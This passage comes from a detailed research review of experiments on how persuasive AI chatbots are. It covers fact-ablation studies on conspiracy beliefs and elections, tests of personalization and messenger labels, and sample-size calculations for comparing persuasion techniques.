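Language models, on the other hand, supply facts easily. The ranking of prompts is good evidence about what works for chatbots of this generation, but much weaker evidence about whether people in general respond more to facts than to stories, because the models may have been worse at telling stories than at supplying facts.

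### How large is 2.29 points?

The same experiments varied other features, which helps to put the advantage of the information prompt in perspective.

| Change | Difference in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | +3.60 pp |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 pp |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | +2.94 pp |
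| Reward model added to open-source models | +2.32 pp |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | +2.29 pp |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 pp |
| Reward model added to commercial models | +0.63 pp |
| Personalization | +0.43 pp |

Choosing the best prompt therefore mattered about as much as adding a reward model to an open-source model. On the smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters), the reward model raised the effect from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, slightly above that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model chose only among replies written under the same prompt, so it must have selected for differences that the prompt labels don't capture. It also raised the number of claims, without any instruction about which technique to prefer.

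The figure for computing power is less reliable than the others. The researchers randomly assigned people to models, but larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides the computing power used to train them. Among the open-source models, which the researchers all trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was 1.83 pp for every tenfold increase in computing power. Among commercial models it was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in scale, differed by more than twice the predicted gain from a tenfold increase.

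The comparison with a single message bears more directly on technique. A message written in advance can include a story or a moral appeal, but it can't answer objections or build rapport over several turns. The messages still had effects of 6.1 pp for GPT-4o and 6.9 pp for GPT-4.5, about two thirds of the conversations' effects, so much of the persuasion evidently doesn't require interaction. Rapport doesn't necessarily explain the rest, because a nine-minute conversation can also include more facts than a 200-word message.

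In the first experiment, the researchers asked people about the same policies again a month later. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained, far less than in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments. Among people who answered both times, the effect of the first conversation fell from 8.8 to 3.2 pp and that of the single message fell from 6.1 to 3.0 pp, so the conversation's advantage had almost disappeared. The researchers report the follow-up results for all prompts combined, so these can't show whether attitudes based on facts last longer than those based on stories.

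### A checklist for comparing techniques

Some of these ambiguities are avoidable. A researcher planning a similar experiment could take the following steps.

- Set the number of turns and the range of words per reply in advance, and make them the same for every technique. Selecting conversations of equal length afterwards doesn't work, because the technique itself affects who stays, and the people left in each group may no longer be comparable.
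- Ask human judges who don't know the assigned prompt to rate how well the model performed the technique, as well as whether it tried. Experienced canvassers would be good judges of deep canvassing.
- Count the claims in every condition, so that readers can see whether the storytelling prompt also removed facts.
- Keep conversations in which the model ignored its prompt. Dropping them undoes the random assignment, since models may fail more often with difficult people.
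- Include a basic prompt as well as a control group, to show what naming a strategy adds.
- Write several versions of each prompt. Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues used only one version per strategy.
- Recruit enough people to detect the differences that matter, which are often only 1 or 2 pp.

### How many people are enough

For two prompts with equal numbers of people, the usual formula is

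n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Here n is the number of people per prompt, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of final ratings after adjusting for first ratings. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

The British data give a realistic value for σ. In the second set of conversations, each prompt had about 3,250 people and the standard error of a difference between two prompts was about 0.40 pp. That standard error equals σ × √(2/n), so σ is 0.40 / √(2/3,250), or about 16 pp. To detect a difference of 1 pp, a researcher then needs

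n = 2 × 2.80² × 16² / 1² ≈ 4,000 people per prompt.

Reliably detecting a 1 pp difference takes 4,000 people per prompt, or 32,000 for eight prompts. Halving the difference to 0.5 pp quadruples the requirement to 16,000 per prompt. Detecting an advantage as large as the information prompt's takes fewer than 800 per prompt. But an experiment with 200 per prompt can reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 pp or more, nearly twice that advantage. If such an experiment finds no difference between storytelling and facts, that is only weak evidence that they are equally persuasive.

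Testing seven prompts against the basic one also raises the risk of at least one false positive. A simple correction divides the 5 percent risk for each comparison by seven, which replaces 1.96 with 2.69 and raises the required sample to about 6,400 people per prompt.

None of this accounts for wording. Suppose the true effects of different versions of a storytelling prompt have a standard deviation of 1 pp, and the same is true of information prompts. Comparing one version of each adds an error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 pp. This is about four times the standard error from sampling people, which is about 0.36 pp with 4,000 people per technique. Recruiting more people would not reduce the wording error. Dividing the same 4,000 people per technique among five versions of each prompt would cut it to √(2/5), or about 0.6 pp.

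## Taking the facts out and leaving the technique in

An information prompt adds facts to a conversation that would have contained some anyway. Taking the facts away is a stricter test. If facts and arguments account for most of the persuasion, a chatbot that may use any technique but no facts should persuade few people, while one limited to facts without technique should persuade about as many as a chatbot with no restrictions. Machine learning researchers call this an *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system and measuring how much worse the system performs.

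### Eight versions of one conversation

Costello, Pennycook and Rand's original conspiracy experiment gave every treated believer evidence, tailoring and courtesy together. Their follow-up ablation study, *Just the Facts* (2026), randomly assigned 1,290 American believers to eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The baseline closely followed the original conversation, and each of the other seven changed one thing. Believers again rated a one-sentence summary of their theory at the start and at the end.

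| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the model to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | Told the model to be as short as it could while still persuading | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Overt | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
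| Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Abstracted Summary | Left the person's own evidence out of the rated sentence | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Belief-First Rating | Took the first rating before people described their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No Facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

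After adjusting for people's first ratings, the researchers estimated No Facts at 7.2 points below the baseline, with a 95 percent interval from 2.8 to 11.4. None of the other versions differed detectably from the baseline. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5 percent ended below the midpoint in the baseline version, compared with 5.7 percent in No Facts.

Several of the unchanged results count against rival explanations. Announcing the AI's aim made little difference, so believers probably weren't just deferring to a machine they took for neutral. Calling the conversation a debate didn't help them resist either. In Abstracted Summary, the sentence people rated didn't mention their particular evidence, yet their belief fell at least as far as when it did. This suggests they hadn't only conceded that the evidence was wrong while still believing the theory.

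Just-the-Facts is the counterpart of No Facts, but it removed less, because the model still answered each believer's own reasons and presumably stayed polite. In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Rand said the team had told the model to skip its usual rapport-building and just present the facts, and that this worked equally well. Rand also guessed that an openly rude chatbot would do worse, but none of the eight versions tested this.

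The 2025 preprint of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, described the No Facts result as a null effect, but the November 2026 version reports a fall in belief of 3.8 points that is distinguishable from zero. Some of this fall would probably have happened without any persuasion. The eight-version study had no untreated group, but Costello and colleagues included one in a second study of 903 believers, which used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 1.4 points among those who only chatted about an unrelated subject. Subtracting that from 3.8 leaves about 2.4 points for the fact-free conversations. They may have had no effect, because the interval around the 3.8-point estimate also extends down to 1.4.

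### How much the facts contributed

Combining the two studies gives a rough picture of every combination of facts and technique.

| | Facts and arguments | No facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **Trying to persuade** | 10.9 (Baseline) | 3.8 (No Facts) |
| **Not trying to persuade** | 11.6 (Just-the-Facts) | 1.4 (unrelated chat) |

Facts add 7.1 points when the model is also trying to persuade and 10.2 points when it isn't. Trying to persuade adds 2.4 points to a conversation without facts and subtracts 0.7 from one with them. Neither contribution is fixed, so the share due to facts depends on whether the model is also trying to persuade. The 10.2 is less certain than the 7.1 because it relies on the 1.4 figure, which comes from a later sample and a newer model.

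The small differences in the table are also imprecise. The interval for Just-the-Facts against the baseline runs from 3.7 points less effective to 4.9 points more effective, so technique could account for a third of the baseline effect and this experiment might not have detected it. Costello and colleagues calculate that each of these comparisons had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect.

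Detecting smaller differences would take a much larger experiment. The width of the interval implies that adjusted final ratings have a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with about 16 in the British political experiments. With the formula from the previous section, a difference of 2 points requires

n = 2 × 2.80² × 21² / 2² ≈ 1,700 people per version,

and most versions had about 130. The researchers put the probability that each of the fact-based versions kept at least half the baseline effect at 97 percent or more. That is good evidence that a large effect doesn't depend on a neutral-seeming AI, a friendly framing or an attempt to persuade. It is not evidence that these things add nothing.

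### What the model did without facts

The model replaced the facts with other persuasive strategies. GPT-4o rated the first message of each conversation on 16 strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. Compared with the baseline, No Facts messages scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence and 0.8 lower on sources and experts. But they scored 1.8 higher on stories, metaphors and examples, and 0.6 higher on empathy and the harms of conspiracy beliefs.

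The 7.2-point gap is therefore between a conversation built on evidence and one built largely on stories. It measures what the facts contributed only if the additional stories had no effect. The facts contributed more than that if the stories helped persuade people, and less if the stories annoyed them. The prompt banned reasoning as well as evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing logic. The preprint's analysis of strategies doesn't separate them either. It found that "reasoning-based tactics" were the only significant mediator of belief change, though that result depends on its own assumptions.

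The Concise version casts some doubt on the idea that more claims mean more persuasion. It cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and from 26.2 claims to 17.7, yet belief fell at least as far. In the British experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion, so cutting this many claims would be expected to reduce the effect by about 2.6 points. The interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes a loss that large. The prediction is only rough, because different models extracted the claims in the two studies, and one study measured belief in conspiracies while the other measured opinions about policies. Still, the extra eight or nine claims in the longer debunking conversations apparently contributed little.

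In the second study, some believers got a single message from the AI instead of a conversation. The message answered their stated reasons, and they couldn't reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation. After adjustment, the single message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. Repeated exchanges may add something, but most of the effect occurs without them.

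### Voters in three countries

Conspiracy theories are unusual in that evidence can contradict them directly. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tried a similar ban on facts in election campaigns, where people's values and loyalties matter more. Participants in the United States, Canada and Poland rated their preference between two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned each participant to an AI that supported one of the two. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

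The main result is the gap between people who talked to opposing AIs, so it is about twice the effect of either AI alone. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also told some of the models to avoid facts, evidence and reason-based strategies.

| Election | People in the experiment | Gap with facts allowed | Gap without facts | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested | |
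| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 41% |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 22% |

The ban reduced the gap by 5.9 points in Canada (interval 2.5 to 9.3) and by 7.7 in Poland (3.7 to 11.8). These arms were larger than those in the conspiracy study, with more than 760 people in each Canadian arm, and the result was the same in both electorates. The finding is therefore much harder to dismiss as peculiar to conspiracy believers.

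The American experiment randomized whether the conversation was about the candidates' policies or their personalities, but it had no fact-free version. The gap was about 3.8 points for policy conversations and about 2 for personality conversations. That fits the same pattern, although a chatbot can also cite facts about a candidate's personality.

The results were less uniform when Lin and colleagues asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. In Canada, the ban cut the effect on voting for Poilievre from 9.8 percentage points to 2.9. In Poland, it reduced the effects on first-round voting by 2.8 points for Trzaskowski and 4.4 for Nawrocki, but neither reduction was distinguishable from zero. A yes-or-no answer about voting registers only the people who switch, so it is less sensitive than a 100-point scale.

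The share of the effect that survived the ban was 35 percent for conspiracy theories, between the Polish and Canadian figures for candidates. These results don't suggest that facts matter less for candidates than for conspiracies, even though voters can agree on the facts and still disagree about what is important. However, the Canadian and Polish conversations dealt with whichever policy issue the participant had called most important, and most policy issues give a chatbot plenty of facts to cite. Neither study took the facts out of an argument over a mainly moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Stories and appeals to principle may be much more persuasive on such questions.

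### What else a ban on facts takes away

A chatbot that isn't allowed to use facts also can't answer many questions. Suppose the resident who opposes the lower speed limit asks how much longer her drive to work will take. The chatbot has to change the subject, and she may well conclude that the answer is bad. Her support could end up lower than if the chatbot had said nothing. Any difference in support between this conversation and an ordinary one would then reflect the harm done by evasiveness as well as the missing facts.

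The problem is probably worse in the conspiracy study. It asked believers to explain their evidence in detail, but in the No Facts version they then received replies from the model stating that the theory was false without addressing any of that evidence. A person could find this dismissive even if the wording was kind. So the ban on facts also removed relevance and responsiveness.

In Poland, Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after the AI argued for Nawrocki without facts, which may be an example of such damage. When an advocate gives no reasons to support a candidate, people may conclude that there are none. But the shift is a before-and-after change in one subgroup, and committed supporters start near the end of the scale, where random changes in their answers are more likely to move them towards the middle. Lin and colleagues had no group that had a neutral conversation,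 so we can't tell how much of the shift would have happened anyway.

Restrictions don't always make a chatbot less persuasive. The Just-the-Facts and Concise instructions both restricted the model, and neither detectably reduced its effect. But a model following either instruction could still answer the person's points, so these results don't show how much evasiveness reduces persuasion.

Two more versions would help separate these explanations. In one, the model would reply to the believer's points with logic alone, for example by pointing out that a plot involving thousands of people would be hard to keep secret. In the other, it would supply many accurate facts about the subject that were unrelated to the person's reasons. If logic alone worked nearly as well as the baseline, checkable facts would be less important than the ban suggests. If the unrelated facts worked, people would be responding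 to the quantity of information rather than its relevance.

### Changing the messenger

In all these conversations, people also know they are talking to a machine. The facts might persuade only because an AI seems impartial, or because people find it less embarrassing to back down in front of one. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o argued against the belief with facts over two rounds. The researchers told half the participants that they were talking to an AI and the other half that they were talking to an expert. Separately, they told the model to write either neutrally or like a human.

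Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points and the other beliefs by 5, a difference Boissin and colleagues found significant. The two kinds of belief therefore responded differently to facts, even though both were factual errors.

A Bayesian comparison favoured a model without any effects of label or style by about 518,000 to 1. That figure covers all six terms that the larger model adds, including interactions, so it averages about 9 to 1 per term, which is solid but not overwhelming evidence.

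Some participants also doubted the "expert" label. In their comments afterwards, 45 percent of the people who saw it clearly described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Dropout was high, at 47.5 percent with the expert label and 42.7 percent with the AI label. The researchers still found no effect of either feature when they assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief.

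Boissin and colleagues replaced one credible source with another, so their result shows that the facts can persuade without being attributed to an AI, but not that they would persuade from any source. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* likewise found no significant difference between an AI label and a human one on written policy messages. The effect was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label, with an interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being seen as AI, not because of it.

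Facts evidently persuade people who doubt the source, but less well than people who trust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, warning some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party made its arguments less persuasive. Across three of the conspiracy experiments, each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect about 2 points larger, though people with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points.

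### When there are few facts to give

Facts are scarce in the days after a sudden event, even when no one bans their use. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run 6 to 8 days after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025. The experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants, respectively, all of whom at least half believed a conspiracy theory about the event. Half were assigned to at least five rounds of conversation with a Gemini model that argued against their theory. A quarter argued with the model about cats and dogs, and a quarter read a list of 15 fact-checked statements about the event with their sources.

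The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the chat about pets. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump or his motives, so the share of the model's sentences that used facts, evidence or logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. The model more often stressed how little anyone knew yet, asked the person questions or recommended credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that experiment the model argued much as it did against older theories.

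The model's success with few facts need not contradict the No Facts result, because the two situations differ. No Facts banned reasoning, while the Gemini model could still argue that nobody had produced evidence of a plot, which is a strong argument when a theory is a week old. The believers also had little evidence of their own, and Costello and colleagues suggest that these beliefs had not yet hardened. The model chose its own strategies, so the experiment can't show which of them worked.

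Asking people questions may change their beliefs somewhat, even without presenting any facts. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that only asked conspiracy believers for their reasons and then for their doubts. Belief fell among these people and among those who wrote down their reasons or doubts without a chatbot. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it compares ratings before and after without an untreated group. The researchers also selected people who had rated their belief between 6 and 9 out of 10, and high scores tend to fall when people answer again.

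The list of facts lowered belief surprisingly little, by only 1.4 points more than a chat about pets in the Trump experiment and 1.0 points more in the Kirk experiment. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment (interval 1.5 to 9.7) and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment (3.4 to 9.5). Some people may have skimmed the list, whereas the conversation required them to read and reply. The list was also the same for everyone, so a believer who suspected the Secret Service had to work out alone which of the 15 statements, if any, addressed that suspicion.

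## Testing whether personalization adds anything

The chatbot's advantage over the fixed list of facts might come from tailoring its arguments to each believer. Tailoring is also a common worry about AI in politics, because a campaign with a voter database could now send each voter a different argument at almost no cost.

### Three meanings of the word

"Personalization" can mean three different things. Suppose again that a chatbot is talking to the resident who opposes the lower speed limit.

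| Kind | What the chatbot knows | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Profile targeting | Her age, education, party or personality, from a survey or database | Stress safe routes to school because she is 34 and has children |
| Stated reasons | Her rating of the plan and her written explanation, before the conversation starts | Open with the figures on commuting times |
| Responsiveness | What she types during the conversation | Answer her when she asks whether buses will slow down too |

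Researchers normally randomize only profile targeting and stated reasons, by giving the model the data or withholding it. They can't remove responsiveness in the same way, because a chatbot can't hold a conversation with the resident while ignoring everything she types. Even an "unpersonalized" chatbot therefore adapts to her. It starts without information about her commute, but she may well complain about it in her first message, and it then has as much information about her objection as the personalized chatbot. The experiment measures the benefit of having this information from the start, plus the benefit of any information she would never have mentioned.

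Personalization can change either information or technique. If a chatbot cites commuting times because it has data on a user's drive to work, it has changed the information. If it gives her the same injury figures as everyone else but explains them with an analogy from her job, it has changed only the technique.

### Half a point in the British experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalization. In their first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's prompt, but no demographic data.

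In the second experiment, the researchers trained models further on conversations, about half of which came with personal data. This data included the participant's rating and explanation, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their attitude, and how important they considered the issue. The third method, used in the second and third experiments, trained a reward model on the same data. The researchers then randomized whether the reward model received a participant's data when it chose among candidate replies.

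Averaged over all methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 pp, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. The average is about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation, and the researchers could distinguish it from zero only because their experiments were so large. With the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing prompts, reliably detecting a difference this small takes

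n = 2 × 2.80² × 16² / 0.43² ≈ 21,700 people per group.

Most other experiments on personalization had a few hundred people per group, so they would usually miss an effect of this size.

The average combines different kinds of personalization. Two of the methods mixed demographic data with stated reasons, so their results can't show which helped. The reward model could use the data only to choose among candidate replies, so information about the resident's commute would not help if none of the candidates mentioned commuting.

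### Testing tailored messages without a conversation

A single written message can't adapt to a reader's replies, so it is a cleaner test of profile targeting than a conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran such a test on 8,587 Americans using the July 2023 version of GPT-4. Participants first reported ten attributes, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words on one of four policy issues. GPT-4 wrote the message for a generic reader, for someone with the participant's real attributes, or for someone with false ones. The researchers instructed it to use the attributes without mentioning them.

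| Message | Effect compared with no message |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 pp |
| Tailored to real attributes | 4.83 pp |
| Tailored to false attributes | 3.12 pp |

The gap between the generic and the accurately tailored messages could be due to chance (P = 0.23). But on two issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO, accurately tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones. Each additional attribute used for tailoring changed the effect by 0.13 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and messages tailored to nine attributes did no better than those tailored to one.

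Whether personalization appears to help depends on the comparison message. On NATO, the generic message had an effect of 8.37 pp, compared with 5.62 pp for messages tailored to real attributes and 0.96 pp for those tailored to false ones. Comparing only the two tailored groups would suggest that targeting adds almost 5 points, because the falsely tailored messages did so badly. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested donation appeals, falsely personalized appeals also did worst in both studies, while correctly personalized ones raised more than generic ones in only one.

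Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have lacked accurate information about what people in narrow demographic groups believe, or may have reduced them to stereotypes. If so, their result reflects the limits of a 2023 model, and later models could be better at targeting.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic and tailored messages with short conversations. Its two experiments, run in May 2024, covered immigration (1,862 Americans) and politics in school classrooms (1,819). GPT-4 wrote a generic message, wrote a message tailored to the person's background, argued with the person over six turns, or conducted a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. The effects mostly ranged from 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations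 were clearly more persuasive than the generic message, and the interview was often the least persuasive.

The arguing version also had the participant's background data, so it combined profile targeting with responsiveness, but it still showed no clear advantage. However, the conversations lasted a few minutes at most, compared with nine in the British experiments, where conversations were more persuasive than single messages. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 percentage points, so they can rule out the large gains that theories of customization predict, but not a gain of half a percentage point.

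They also had GPT-4o summarize the core argument of each text in one sentence, and found that the arguments were much the same in every version, so tailoring had mostly changed the presentation. Their experiments therefore test personalization more as a technique than as a way of choosing which facts to give.

### Studies that found an advantage

The best-known evidence that personalization adds something comes from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They ran seven small studies with 1,788 people, using messages that ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 had tailored to personality, moral values and similar traits. In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3. In one pair, for example, one advertisement was written for an "extraverted and enthusiastic" person and the other for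 a "reserved and quiet" one. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, preference for the extravert's advertisement rose by 0.40 standard deviations. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted preferences, but agreeableness did not.

When Matz and colleagues repeated the study with 471 people, the same three traits mattered, but the effects were smaller (0.29 for extraversion and 0.16 for openness). Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

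These two studies measured which advertisement people found more effective, not whether either one changed their opinion of iPhones. They also had no generic advertisement, and each person chose between a message written for their own end of a trait and one written for the opposite end. A preference for the matched message could therefore come from disliking the mismatched one, as with NATO. Advertising a phone also differs from arguing for a policy. People who already know what a phone does may choose based on which image of its owner they like, while a case for sanctions has to give reasons.

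*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) extended the idea to political advertisements. According to Noels and colleagues, people in its four studies judged advertisements that matched their personality to be more persuasive than generic ones. This result concerns people's judgements of the advertisements, not changes in their attitudes.

In a published letter, Teeny and Matz objected that a null result was to be expected from "simple sociodemographics" and that personality and moral values would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that attributes such as party and race strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have this information about voters. They agreed that other data or better models might produce a benefit. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating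 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, suggest that different definitions of personalization explain part of the conflict between Matz's findings and the British ones. No experiment described here settles the dispute. That would require a large study that combines personality data, a generic comparison message and a measure of attitude change.

### What an 81 percent increase in odds means

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Participants whose opponent was GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2 percent higher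 odds of greater agreement with their opponent than those whose opponent was a human without them (interval 26.0 to 160.7 percent).

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 30 percent of people would finish above the midpoint of the scale, on their opponent's side, after debating a human. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.2 percent gives 0.78, which is a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44 percent, an increase of 14 percentage points. If only 10 percent would have finished there after debating a human, the same increase in odds raises the probability to 17 percent, an increase of 7 points.

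Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time, leaving out ties. This is the same odds ratio expressed as a probability, since 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644.

Neither version gives the average change in attitude, which is what the British experiments measured. For that, Salvi and colleagues ran a simple linear regression, though they consider it less suitable for a five-point scale. GPT-4 with data moved people 0.36 points further than a human did (interval 0.12 to 0.60). The scale covers four points from end to end, so this equals

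0.36 / 4 × 100 = 9 pp,

with an interval from 3 to 15. An effect of 9 pp is substantial by the standards of this research, but it is much more modest than "81 percent" suggests.

The 81.2 percent increase in the odds combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of replacing a human opponent with GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent compared with a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. The contribution of the data is the ratio of the two results, 1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487, or an increase of 48.7 percent.

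The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected value is P = 0.07, and the interval runs from a decrease of 2.9 percent to an increase of 127.6 percent. They now urge caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage over humans to personalization rather than to its general persuasiveness.

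A rough conversion puts the corrected estimate on the same scale as the British one. If points on the scale are proportional to the logarithm of the odds ratio, the data added

0.36 × ln(1.487) / ln(1.812) ≈ 0.24 points, or 6 pp.

The same conversion gives an interval from about −0.4 to 12 pp, which includes the British estimate of 0.43 pp, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The debate experiment had only 150 people in each of its two GPT-4 groups, too few to distinguish an effect of 0.5 pp from one of 10 pp.

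The personal data might still have helped more in these debates than in the British conversations. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in GPT-4's writing style with and without the data, and suspect that the data instead changed which issues it raised. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each of three stages. With room for only one or two points, choosing the right ones may matter more than in a long conversation that covers many.

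The 81.2 percent gain was measured against a human, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data" and describes a consensus that personalization is decisive. It then personalizes the messages in the same way for every model it tests, so its experiment can't check that assumption. Until recently, there was also little evidence to pool. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalization.

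### Same arguments, different framing

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) separated presentation from content more strictly. The researchers told 407 British participants about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. The assistant used the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone, but for half the participants it explained them with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. Separately, it added praise, friendly greetings and emojis for half the participants.

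The plain assistant persuaded people most. The researchers measured persuasion as the fall in confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Tailoring alone reduced this fall by 7.06 points and warmth alone reduced it by 7.16. The interaction between them was +11.25 points, which offset most of the combined loss, so the warm, tailored assistant was about as persuasive as the plain one.

The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, but the extra words added no information about the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding may have diluted the arguments, or that the tailoring and praise may have revealed an intent to persuade. Their assistant announced its tailoring, while GPT-4 in Hackenburg and Margetts's study had to hide it, so covert tailoring might have reduced persuasion less.

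The negative effects are uncertain. The experiment could reliably detect standardized effects of 0.20 or more, but the estimates for tailoring and warmth were both about 0.15. Statistically significant estimates from studies too small to detect them reliably are often exaggerated, so the experiment is better evidence that personal framing adds little than that it does harm. The participants also had no earlier opinions about the invented city, so they had no existing reasons for the assistant to address.

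A single conversation may be too short for personalization to build trust. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who discussed relationship advice with a model on five consecutive days. Each person used a version of the model that had no personal information, remembered the earlier conversations, or had a profile from a detailed survey. How close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The study didn't test attempts to change people's views of a policy, so it doesn't show whether a model becomes more persuasive as it learns more about a person over several days.

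### Responsiveness remains largely untested

In policy conversations, giving a model background data about the person adds little to its effect on attitudes. Responding to the reasons the person gives may still matter, since the chatbots without this data could do that too.

In the conspiracy experiments, conversations were more persuasive than a fixed list of facts, which suggests that answering people's own reasons matters. But tailoring may explain only part of that advantage, because the conversations also required more attention.

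Lin and colleagues' election experiments show why tests of personalization need a comparison group that gets untailored answers. Yazan and colleagues recount that personalization ranked as the most effective strategy in an analysis of three experiments, but every participant in those experiments got personalized answers. When a fourth experiment included a group without personalized answers, there was no significant difference between the groups.

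Researchers could test whether relevance matters by giving some people a reply to someone else's objection. Each participant would explain their objection to a policy and then read one message. One group would read a reply to their own objection, and another would read a reply written for someone with a different objection to the same policy. For example, the resident worried about her commute might read a careful reply about the cost of road signs. A third group would read a generic message, in case answering the wrong objection makes a message less persuasive. All the messages would have the same length and number of claims. By the earlier formula, about 450 people per group should be enough to detect a 3 pp gain from answering the right objection.

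## Checking whether the claim count is really the cause

In the British experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. This doesn't establish that the claims caused the increase, because other features of the conversations may have changed along with the number of claims, and people who received many claims may have differed from people who received few.

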